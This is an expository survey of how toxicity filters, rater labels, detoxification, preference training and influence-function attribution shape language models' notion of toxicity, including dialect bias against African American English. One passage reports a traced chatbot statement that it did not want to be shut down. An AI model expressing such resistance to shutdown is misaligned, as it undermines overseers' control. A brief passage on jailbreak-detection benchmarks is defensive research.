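A word list can't tell a racist page from a page about racism. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to do better by asking which pages make a hateful statement more predictable. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on unfiltered web text and wrote "trigger phrases", short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as a slogan typical of white supremacists. They appended each phrase *t* to the opening of each document *d* and computed how likely the model found it:

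$$s(d) = \max_t \, \log p(t \mid d)$$

If the slogan reads like a natural continuation of a document, the document probably expresses similar views. The final filter removed documents that scored above −4.0, which made the corpus 3.7% smaller.

Ngo and colleagues first filtered text with a word list, then removed text that made phrases such as white supremacist slogans more likely under a language model. The sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" should pass the second filter because it doesn't make such a slogan more likely, but the word list removes it first.

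Eleven people from the researchers' own organisation, the AI company Cohere, checked samples of the ranking:

| Type of document | Share of those marked for removal | Share of those marked to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Discussing or opposing harmful views | 5.86% | 0.80% |
| Harmless | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

Harmful text is about 14 times as common in the documents the ranking marks for removal as in those it keeps. The ranking also picks out text that argues against harmful views, because a page that quotes a racist claim to refute it also makes the claim more predictable. Removing the top tenth of the ranking would delete about 61% of the harmful documents and 45% of those that discuss or oppose such views. The final filter set a higher bar for removal, so it deleted less of both. Still, if models learn what counts as toxic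 largely from people's reactions to abuse, this kind of filter removes many of those reactions along with the abuse.

The researchers chose the phrases, but which documents counted as similar depended on the model. Models with 128 and 355 million weights didn't reliably find relevant text. Even the large one worked better with phrases about politics than with phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because its corpus contained a lot of news. Text that an earlier model fails to recognize can therefore remain in a later model's training data. The choice of filter also matters, since Perspective would have missed most of the text that this one removed.

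### Labels and the people who give them

Classifier filters and most detoxification methods depend on labels. Sap and colleagues looked for dialect bias in two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

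The correlations don't show that the raters were wrong. The smaller set came from searches for terms in a hate-speech database, which may have returned AAE tweets that really were offensive. But the classifiers that the researchers trained on these labels made errors even by the raters' own standard. The one trained on the smaller set flagged 46% of the AAE tweets that raters had *not* called offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in White-aligned English. For "abusive" in the larger set, the rates were 26% and 4.5%. Training had therefore widened a dialect gap in the labels.

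Sap and colleagues tested whether the raters' ignorance of dialect contributed. They had three separate groups of paid raters judge 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its probable dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend *anyone*, raters answered "yes" 42.5% of the time in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

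This is causal evidence about labels, because the tweets stayed the same and only the information given to raters changed. About 75% of the raters were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment did not measure how much a classifier trained on the new labels would improve.

The wording of the question affected raters' answers at least as much as the information about dialect did. Raters who saw only the tweet said "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether it could offend anyone, but 26.9% of the time when asked whether it offended them. On either question, two raters gave the same answer about 75% of the time. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.48 for "anyone" and 0.30 for "you", where 1 is perfect. A dataset's designer can probably change the example sentence's label by choosing between these questions.

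*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two US studies of whether raters' own beliefs also affect their ratings. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five were only vulgar. The other was closer to normal labelling practice, with 173 people, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs.

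In the study with 641 people, those who scored higher on the racist-beliefs scale tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51). The variation in belief scores was associated with about a third of the variation in ratings of how racist the posts were. Black participants rated these posts as slightly more offensive than White participants did, averaging 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

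The results for AAE were much weaker. The correlation between racist beliefs and rating AAE posts as racist was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and no belief or identity was significantly associated with how offensive people found the posts. Black and White raters didn't differ significantly. The AAE posts in this study contained no swearing, so they are a poor match for "I saw his ass yesterday". In the other study, AAE posts could contain swearing, and conservative raters found them somewhat more offensive and more racist (regression coefficients of 0.14 and 0.21, which aren't on the same scale as the correlations). The rater's race still made no difference. On this evidence, replacing White raters with Black ones wouldn't obviously keep the example sentence from being labelled toxic, but telling raters about the dialect might.

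Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings given by different groups of people. For anti-Black posts, the scores' correlation with racism ratings was 0.29 among people who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 among those who scored low. But the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), both correlations are low, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot.

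### What detoxification does to minority language

Labels that associate AAE with toxicity also affect models that developers train or steer to avoid toxic text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods based on the Civil Comments labels to GPT-2 medium. The first trained the model further on non-toxic comments. The second, PPLM, adjusted the model's activations using a toxicity classifier. The third, GeDi, combined the model's predictions with those of a smaller model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

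The table shows perplexity on tweets, where higher means that the model finds the text harder to predict. The figures in brackets compare each result with the original GPT-2. (Choosing among finished continuations doesn't change perplexity, so that method isn't included.)

| Tweets | GPT-2 | Further training | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, White-aligned English | 70 | 222 (×3.2) | 160 (×2.3) | 202 (×2.9) |
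| Non-toxic, White-aligned English | 62 | 156 (×2.5) | 133 (×2.1) | 95 (×1.5) |
| Non-toxic, AAE | 193 | 540 (×2.8) | 425 (×2.2) | 328 (×1.7) |
| Non-toxic, mentioning a minority | 129 | 425 (×3.3) | 555 (×4.3) | 384 (×3.0) |

Xu and colleagues describe the increase for AAE as disproportionately large. That is true in absolute terms, but GPT-2 was already three times worse on AAE than on White-aligned English, and the relative increase was only slightly larger for AAE. The last row shows that with all three methods, harmless tweets that mention a minority became harder to predict by a larger factor than toxic tweets did, because the methods treated words like "gay" and "Muslim" as abuse.

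The dialect gap becomes much wider at stronger settings. When the researchers turned up GeDi, perplexity on AAE rose from about 3 times that on White-aligned English to almost 400 times. Paid raters also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with GPT-2's own. The detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts for fluency, style and especially staying on topic, and they tended to change the subject when given the start of a sentence like the example. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the general loss of quality probably came from training on news comments and testing on tweets.

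Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern when they filtered the pretraining corpus with Perspective instead of adjusting a finished model. Loss rose more on AAE tweets than on tweets in White-aligned English. It also rose more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both almost equally well. Among the ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, yet filtering raised loss on that text the most. Filtering therefore probably did not just magnify existing gaps.

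Human ratings also weaken the evidence that AAE prompts trigger toxic output. With AAE tweets as prompts, the unfiltered model had a 0.72 probability of producing at least one continuation that Perspective flagged, compared with 0.59 for White-aligned prompts. When people rated 100 continuations for each dialect, the average toxicity was 0.11 for AAE and 0.10 for White-aligned prompts. Much of the apparent difference therefore came from how Perspective scores the dialect. After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the text that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. In the most strictly filtered model, 30% of continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", so optimising further against the score would mainly teach the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

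A small rise in loss doesn't prove that a method is harmless, either. Suppose a filter checks finished text and accepts at least a share ε of it. Welbl and colleagues prove that this can't raise the loss per token by more than

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

for a document of *n* tokens. With 100 tokens and a filter that rejects 99% of outputs, the limit is 0.046, which is tiny next to the model's normal loss of about 2.4. Such a filter could refuse every sentence about actresses and the average loss would barely show it.

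Welbl and colleagues didn't tell their raters about dialect. They defend this choice by arguing that a model has no identity of its own, so it shouldn't use reclaimed slurs even if members of a group can use them safely among themselves. That rule is reasonable for a model's output, but a corpus filter applies it to the training data, and a model trained without any friendly uses of a word is likely to have trouble recognising one.

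These 2021 experiments used small models trained only to predict text. Chatbots now get much of their behaviour from preference training, where researchers have since found a similar dialect problem.

### Preferences, principles and earlier models

In the usual form of preference training, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request and a judgement of which is better. They often train a *reward model* on these pairs, a network that gives each answer *y* a score *r*. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends on the difference between their scores:

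$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

If *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 0, the predicted chance that people prefer *a* is 88%. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers.

Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the result of this formula, so preference pairs can teach a model that one answer is ruder than another, but not where acceptable ends and toxic begins. Even if both answers in a pair are abusive, one is still marked as preferred. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a likely example. GPT-4 Turbo checked a sample from existing preference datasets and rated the rankings as mostly accurate, with a mismatch in only 0.9% of cases, but it often judged the preferred answer to be dishonest or potentially harmful.

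Developers may pay people to choose the better answer in each pair, with written guidelines about what to reward. They may instead have a language model choose, sometimes with a list of written principles in its prompt, or they may skip comparisons and train on answers that an earlier model wrote. Suppose a user tells a chatbot "I saw his ass yesterday" and gets one reply in the same style and another in formal English. If the guidelines or principles ask for "respectful" answers, the rater or judging model has to decide whether the first reply is respectful. When a model decides, its own implicit notion of toxicity passes into the model being trained.

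Judging models can disagree. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, with those of a specialised reward model and found that they often conflicted, though this doesn't show which was right. A developer who switches judges may therefore change the criterion even if the written principles stay the same.

Offensive language may play only a small part in what these datasets reward. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) ran Detoxify on a sample from Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. Nearly all the answers scored close to zero, whether chosen or rejected. High scores were more common among the rejected answers, so people did tend to reject toxic ones. But most pairs offer little to learn about toxicity, so how raters treated the remaining pairs could matter a lot. Detoxify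 is also poorly suited to the example sentence, because it counts profanity as toxic whatever the tone.

Some of the judgements may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives examples in which raters scored more harmful content as less harmful, or rated two requests for the same dangerous information about a reactor differently because of their technical wording. These are selected cases about harm, so they don't establish how often raters of rude language do the same. But a reward model fits the patterns in the ratings, including those that no rater would defend.

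The best recent evidence on dialect is *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), which tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language (its term for AAE) and White Mainstream English. The models agreed with human preferences less often on the African American Language texts, by 4% on average, and frequently scored them lower than their counterparts. They also favoured replies in White Mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language, so the formal reply in the example would probably get the higher score.

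The reward models may score the dialect low because they give higher scores to text that looks edited or formal, rather than because they rate the dialect as toxic. The effect on users is similar, since training on these rewards pushes the chatbot away from the dialect either way. If a developer later uses that chatbot to write training text, the dialect becomes even rarer in the training data.

### Does post-training create a criterion or select one?

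Post-training might give a model a new criterion for toxicity, or it might only choose among criteria that the model learned in pretraining. The mathematics of preference training seems at first to favour selection. If training works as intended, the new model's probability for an answer *y* to a request *x* is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$$

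where π_base is the probability before training, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model would write the AAE reply 20% of the time and the formal one 80%. If the formal reply has a reward 2 points higher and β is 1, its odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the AAE reply falls to about 3%. Training only reweights answers that the base model could already give.

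But the same equation allows almost any result. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, any model can be treated as a fine-tuned version of any other, for some choice of reward. Even a reward that favoured insults under some arbitrary condition would produce that behaviour, as long as the base model could write insults. The important question is how far real preference data moves a reward model away from what it learned in pretraining.

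A reward model is usually built from a language model, and Christian and colleagues tested whether it keeps that model's values. They took ten leading reward models built on either Llama, from Meta, or Gemma, from Google, and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

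The pattern also held across 54 versions of the prompt and established word lists from psychology. Llama-based models preferred words about individual achievement ("agency"), and Gemma-based models preferred words about relationships ("communion"). The difference was medium-sized. The purely pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words, so it was there before any preference training.

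Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families on the same data with the same settings. The gap between the families was widest at the beginning, narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. This looks like selection, or at least a starting point that preferences only partly overwrite. They cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, which also found that the gap narrowed without closing.

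The same experiments can also support the view that preferences create criteria. Training on around 100,000 or more preference pairs removed most of the difference between the Llama and Gemma versions. The Gemma version learned to reward words like "choice" more highly, and the Llama version did the same for "families", so both learned something from the preferences that neither had started with. The gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs in another team's reward models, but that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values. In an extra test with a third model family, Qwen, the gap remained after 100,000 pairs.

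The gaps that persisted may also come from the training method. Christian and colleagues trained their reward models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of changing all of the model's weights. This may limit how far a model can move from its starting point. Training all the weights on the same preference pairs would show whether the preferences or the method caused the gaps.

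They didn't test toxicity, and their result may apply to it only in part. They accept that preference training deals effectively with style, tone and harmful content, and rudeness is closer to tone than a preference for freedom over love is. The evidence on toxicity itself is mostly about what models still represent internally after further training. Preference training leaves the internal distinction between toxic and acceptable text largely intact, and chatbots still represent harmful requests as harmful after being further trained to accept them. This supports selection as the explanation for how models represent toxicity. It is weaker evidence about where they draw the line between toxic and acceptable text, because a model can keep every distinction it learned in pretraining and still learn a new rule for which of them count.

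In the 4chan experiment, the model pretrained on 10% 4chan text wrote more toxic text than the model pretrained without any, but after preference training it wrote much less than the other model. Pretraining seems to have affected how well the model could learn from the preferences. If preference training had simply imposed its own criterion, the two models should have ended up about equally toxic, and if it had left the base model's habits alone, the first should have stayed more toxic. After preference training, though, the researchers measured only what the models wrote. To compare the models' judgements too, researchers could train both on the same preference pairs, including some friendly replies in AAE, and then ask each whether "I saw his ass yesterday" is toxic.

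## Tracing toxic output back to training text

Retraining a model without some text is the most direct way to find out whether that text taught it to write insults. But GPT-2's corpus had about 8 million web pages, so testing each page this way would take about 8 million training runs. Training data attribution methods try to estimate the effect of removing a text from a single trained model. Most of them trace what a model writes, so they provide only indirect evidence about how it judges toxicity.

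### The influence function

The classic attribution method is the *influence function*, which estimates how a model would change if one training text counted for slightly more. Let *J*(θ) be the average loss over *N* training texts for a model with weights θ, and let θ* be the weights that minimise it. Now give one text *z* a little extra weight, ε. The quantity to minimise becomes *J*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ), where *L* is the loss on that text, and the best weights shift to θ(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

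$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

This holds for every small ε, so the left side doesn't change as ε changes. Taking its derivative at ε = 0 gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

*H* is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. A text's gradient pushes the weights, and the rest of the training data pushes back harder the further they move. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian gives how far the weights move before the two pushes balance.

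Nobody wants to read a list of a billion weight changes, so researchers pick a quantity *f* that they care about, such as the log-probability of a toxic completion. By the chain rule, the influence of *z* on *f* is

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

A positive influence means more weight on the text makes the toxic completion more probable. Papers differ on the sign, so all scores below follow this convention. The influence divided by *N* estimates the effect of adding one more copy of the text, and the negative of that value estimates the effect of deleting one.

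Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of *f* for some toxic completion is (1, 2). The loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | (−2, 0) | (0, −0.5) |
| After multiplying by the inverse Hessian | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
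| Influence on the toxic completion | 1 | 2 |
| Plain gradient similarity (no Hessian) | 2 | 1 |

Text A's gradient is four times as large as text B's, but A changes a weight where the loss on the other training texts rises fastest. Each text therefore moves its weight by the same distance. The toxic completion depends twice as much on B's weight, so B has twice the influence. Plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, wrongly ranks A first. In a corpus of 1,000 texts, an extra copy of B would raise the log-probability of the completion by about 0.002, making the completion roughly 0.2% more likely.

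### Why large models need an approximation

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, like the one Welbl and colleagues trained, it has about 2 × 10¹⁸ entries and is far too large to store or invert.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, but large models have many equally good sets, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates how the finished model would change if it had to fit the text better while staying close to its present outputs and weights. The formula is the same except that *G* + λ*I* replaces *H*. *G* is an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative curvature, and the *damping* term λ penalizes any change to the weights.

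The researcher's choice of damping value, λ, can change which text ranks as more influential. In the two-weight example, λ = 1 gives both texts an influence of 0.67, and any larger value puts A first.

Grosse and colleagues invert the damped matrix with a method called *EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It first treats each layer separately and ignores how weights in different layers interact. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the product of the activation coming in and the gradient at the layer's output. EK-FAC assumes that these two are statistically independent, which lets one small matrix for the inputs and one for the outputs stand in for the layer's huge one:

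$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx C_{\text{in}} \otimes C_{\text{out}}$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with a trillion entries. The two small matrices determine a set of directions in which the loss curves independently. The independence assumption gets the curvature along these directions partly wrong, so the "eigenvalue correction" measures it again from data. The last step adds λ to each curvature and divides by the result, as in the example with 2 and 0.5.

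Grosse and colleagues multiply each query's gradient by the inverse matrix only once, then compare the result with the gradient of each training text. Calculating those gradients still takes a lot of compute, so they searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, though they applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They also looked only at the weights in the MLP layers.

EK-FAC's influence estimates matched those of an older, much slower method, but both methods estimated the answer to the modified question. Grosse and colleagues say earlier work found that influence functions matched actual retraining poorly, and they don't test how well the modified question captures what happens in training. A high score is therefore a prediction about the effect of slightly adjusting a finished model, which isn't quite the counterfactual needed to establish where a behaviour came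 from.

### What influences a large model

One of the queries that Grosse and colleagues traced was a chatbot's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the statement, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage came from a novel in which a computer pleads with its human crew to stay. Larger models generally seemed to draw on text with related ideas, even when it shared few words with the query.

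If this also applies to toxic output, a small model's insults would trace back to pages with the same swear words, while a large model's might trace back to pages where people treat each other with contempt in different words. In both cases, the influence would probably be spread thinly over many passages, as Grosse and colleagues found for their queries, so a model may not have learned to insult people from any particular page.

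They also found that a training passage had much influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For example, if someone on a forum posts an insult and someone else replies "that was uncalled for", the reply should help a model predict that people object after an insult. It should have almost no influence on whether the model writes the insult.

Text with no visible connection to the query can also score as influential, as the Anglican churches example shows. The pages ranked most influential for a toxic completion may therefore include few toxic ones, and it's hard to tell whether this reflects the model or an error in the estimate. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on pretraining data didn't check whether the high-scoring examples had the property in question.

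### Removing the most influential text

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tested the influence of training text on toxicity by deleting the most influential text and training again. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens from the open copy of GPT-2's corpus. They first tried tracing the model's own completions, but too few were toxic and they were too similar. So they took prompts with their original completions from RealToxicityPrompts, kept the pairs whose completion Detoxify classified as toxic, and averaged the gradients of those pairs. Then they used EK-FAC to score every training example against that average.

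The results were poor. Removing up to 10% of the training data cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the data cut toxicity by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%.

A plain Detoxify filter worked better here than estimating which text had the most effect, if the aim is to find text whose removal makes a model less toxic. Replacing every training example that Detoxify scored above 0.25 with clean text lowered the same model's expected maximum toxicity by 39%, from 0.557 to 0.339, without worsening perplexity. It probably helped that the replacement text kept the corpus at its original size.

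Coalson and colleagues attribute the failure partly to ordinary language. Toxic completions also contain "the", commas and normal grammar, so training text that makes a model more fluent in general gets a high score. They correct for this by also averaging the gradients of non-toxic queries and subtracting that influence.

In the two-weight example, suppose the gradient for non-toxic completions is (0, 1.8). Text B then has an influence of 1.8 on non-toxic completions. Subtracting this from its influence of 2 on the toxic completion leaves a *differential* score of 0.2. Text A has no influence on non-toxic completions, so it keeps its score of 1 and ranks first again.

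Their second correction is to score tokens instead of whole documents. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient also splits into one part per token. The score for token *j* of document *i* is

$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}\, \tilde H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x_{ij})$$

where each *g* is an average query gradient and *H̃* is the EK-FAC approximation. (The paper drops the minus sign partway through its derivation.) A long article with one abusive quotation no longer has to count as toxic or harmless all the way through.

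The highest-scoring tokens alone weren't a good selection, so Coalson and colleagues first ranked documents by how many influential tokens (those in the top 1% of scores) they contained and how high those tokens scored. They then worked down the ranking, selecting each influential token and the token on either side of it, until they had 2% of the corpus, or about 20 million tokens.

### Training against the selected tokens

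They then kept those tokens in the corpus but reversed their effect on training. With *T* for the selected tokens and *p* for the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the new loss is

$$L_{\text{IF-Guide}} = -\sum_{j \notin T} \ln p_j \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \ln p_j$$

Here λ controls the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to damping. With λ = 1, a selected token with a probability of 0.1 adds −2.3 to the loss. If the probability falls to 0.01, it adds −4.6, which lowers the loss. Training therefore makes the token less likely, whereas normal training would make it more likely.

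The table compares IF-Guide with other methods on Pythia-1B. Both toxicity columns give expected maximum toxicity. Detoxify scores the first, and a classifier trained on ToxiGen to recognise implicit toxicity scores the second. RAD uses a separate reward model to steer the choice of each next token.

| Method | Toxicity (Detoxify) | Toxicity (ToxiGen classifier) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.548 | 18.7 |
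| Word-list filter | 0.458 | 0.450 | 18.5 |
| Detoxify filter | 0.375 | 0.404 | 18.6 |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.401 | 19.1 |
| RAD | 0.162 | 0.286 | not reported |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.245 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced the toxicity of the model's writing by a factor of about five, as scored by Detoxify, while filtering with Detoxify reduced it by less than half. IF-Guide also made the model less fluent, raising perplexity by 19%, and by 29% in a Llama model of similar size. In models that had already finished pretraining, IF-Guide still reduced toxicity by a factor of three to five and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

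This makes IF-Guide a promising way to detoxify small models, but it isn't strong evidence about where their toxicity came from. The comparison with filtering changes both how the researchers found the text and what they did with it. Training a model to avoid 20 million tokens is a much stronger intervention than leaving them out. To separate the two effects, researchers could apply the same penalty to tokens from a word list, or to sentences that Detoxify flags. If that worked equally well, the influence scores would have contributed little.

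Tokens chosen using scores from Pythia-160M also worked about as well for larger models as tokens chosen with the larger models themselves. Scoring a billion tokens took 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M, compared with 145 hours with a Llama model before any speed-ups. The similar results suggest that the scores mostly reflect how language models in general process the text, rather than how one particular model learned from it. Grosse and colleagues found large differences between models, though their two models were much further apart in size.

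Coalson and colleagues also claim that IF-Guide models don't encode toxic representations in their layers, and part of their evidence is convincing. On prompts where the original model was about to write a toxic word, the intermediate layers of the IF-Guide model never gave such words an average probability above 0.004.

However, a steering experiment in IF-Guide suggests that the model still distinguishes toxic from non-toxic prompts. The paper computes a toxicity direction from the model's activations on both kinds of prompt. Adding the direction had no effect, but subtracting it raised expected maximum toxicity to 1.0. The paper interprets this as a learned direction that suppresses toxicity. A model that suppresses toxic text in response to toxic prompts must represent something about which prompts are toxic. So training with IF-Guide may have changed how the model uses the distinction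 without removing it, much as preference training does.

### Detoxify at both ends

IF-Guide uses Detoxify both to select the toxic completions that serve as queries and to score the results, which is the main problem with treating the method as a trace of toxicity. The influence function estimates which training tokens make those completions more probable. The completions count as toxic only because Detoxify scored them that way, so the method traces Detoxify's notion of toxicity through the training data.

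Detoxify might well flag "I saw his ass yesterday", and a sentence like this could then become a toxic query. The influence function would find friendly posts in African American English that make such sentences more likely, and IF-Guide would train the model against them. The calculations would be correct and toxicity as Detoxify measures it would fall, so nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake.

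The two toxicity columns in the table give some idea of how much the choice of classifier matters. Filtering with Detoxify reduces toxicity more than DPO does when the output is scored with Detoxify, but the two are about equal when it is scored with the ToxiGen classifier. IF-Guide's advantage over the filter also shrinks with the ToxiGen classifier, from 3.2 times less toxic to 1.6 times.

IF-Guide still comes first in both columns, so its advantage doesn't come only from quirks of Detoxify. But the second classifier only scored the output. Detoxify picked the queries, and the model was never prompted to judge what is toxic. Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that their findings inherit the classifiers' limitations, including possible demographic biases. Queries rated by people would be an improvement, although the method would then trace those people's notion of toxicity.

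### Unlearning whole datasets

Researchers can check whether influence scores predict the effects of retraining more easily for a few large datasets than for millions of pages. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, ran this check with a 125-million-weight model and eight corpora, including Wikipedia, books, news and general web pages. They retrained the model without each corpus in turn, for the same number of steps, and measured how much worse it became at predicting hateful statements from ToxiGen. Removing general web pages or BookCorpus, a collection of books, worsened these predictions most.

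They compared these results with several estimates, including their own method, UnTrac. UnTrac starts from the finished model and trains it in reverse on one corpus, moving the weights so that the loss on that corpus goes *up*:

$$\theta_{i} = \theta_{i-1} + \eta\,\nabla L(z_i, \theta_{i-1})$$

Here η is the size of each step. If the model also gets worse at predicting hateful statements, the corpus probably helped it predict them. A faster version, UnTrac-Inv, makes the model unlearn the hateful statements and checks which training corpora the model then predicts worse. This takes one round of unlearning instead of eight.

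With corpora of equal size, the average correlation with the retraining results was 0.42 for UnTrac's estimates and 0.37 for UnTrac-Inv's. Two versions of Hessian-based influence had correlations of −0.07 and −0.04, no better than guessing.

The gap may be less impressive than it looks. Isonuma and Titov chose UnTrac's settings based on its results on ToxiGen, the same test used for the comparison. One of the Hessian-based versions used only ten steps of an iterative method that, according to Grosse and colleagues, often needs thousands. Neither version was EK-FAC. A correlation of 0.42 also accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between corpora. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that compares the effects of training forwards and in reverse. It reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch,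 though not specifically for toxicity.

The retraining results are more useful than the estimates. Gehman and colleagues had suggested that toxic text in GPT-1's book corpus might explain the model's toxic output, but they had only a correlation. Isonuma and Titov show that removing books from the training data makes hateful statements less predictable, at least for a very small model. Longpre and colleagues found that removing books also made models slightly worse at identifying toxic text. Quarrels in books, and characters' reactions to them, could plausibly help models both predict hateful statements and identify toxic text, but neither experiment shows which passages were responsible.

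### Abuse and refusals look alike

Like IF-Guide's differential scores, several newer methods try to ignore the ordinary words in toxic text. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* separates the "critical" tokens that make a text unsafe from the "neutral" ones that keep it fluent, such as stop words and harmless facts. The method removes the noise that neutral tokens add before comparing training examples with a few unsafe targets. This improved detection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training) and gender bias. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace undesirable outputs to training examples and tokens using the gradients of a model's internal representations, because they consider methods based on weight gradients unreliable.

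Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) show in their *DATE-LM* benchmark that harmless examples resembling unsafe ones can confuse attribution methods, as neutral words can. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless chatbot conversations and trained models on the mixture. Attribution methods then had to rank the training examples by their connection to a separate set of unsafe examples. A harder version added look-alikes to the harmless conversations, such as a toxic request followed by a refusal.

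The scores below are for a Llama model with about a billion weights. They measure how well each method ranks the unsafe examples at the top, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score about 0.01.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.76 | 0.60 |
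| Gradient similarity, ignoring length | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Refusals made every attribution method less accurate but hardly affected the two classifiers. Some other classifiers did badly in both versions. With a larger Llama model, refusals lowered the score for activation similarity from a nearly perfect 0.99 to 0.59. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are very sensitive to similarities in style, even when the intent differs.

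This confusion is a problem for studying how models learn what toxicity is. A toxic request followed by a refusal contains both abuse and a reaction to it. If models learn what counts as toxic from such reactions, a method that groups the reactions with the abuse loses the difference in the data that matters most here.

Methods that ignore the length of the gradient generally did better than methods that use it, such as the influence function. In the two-weight example, comparing only directions gives text A a similarity of 0.45 and text B 0.89, because A's large gradient no longer counts in its favour. This happens to give the correct ranking without a Hessian. If some training examples have large gradients for reasons unrelated to toxicity, ignoring length will often help.

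The benchmark is slightly unfair to influence functions, though. It scores methods on how well they find unsafe text, while influence functions estimate which text affects the model's behavior. A refusal that repeats a toxic request could change how likely the model is to write toxic text, but testing this requires retraining the model without it. Jiao and colleagues retrained models after removing the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS, an attribution method, and this made the models safer. So the rankings picked out text with some effect, even if they are a bad substitute for a safety classifier.

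### Looking for exact matches

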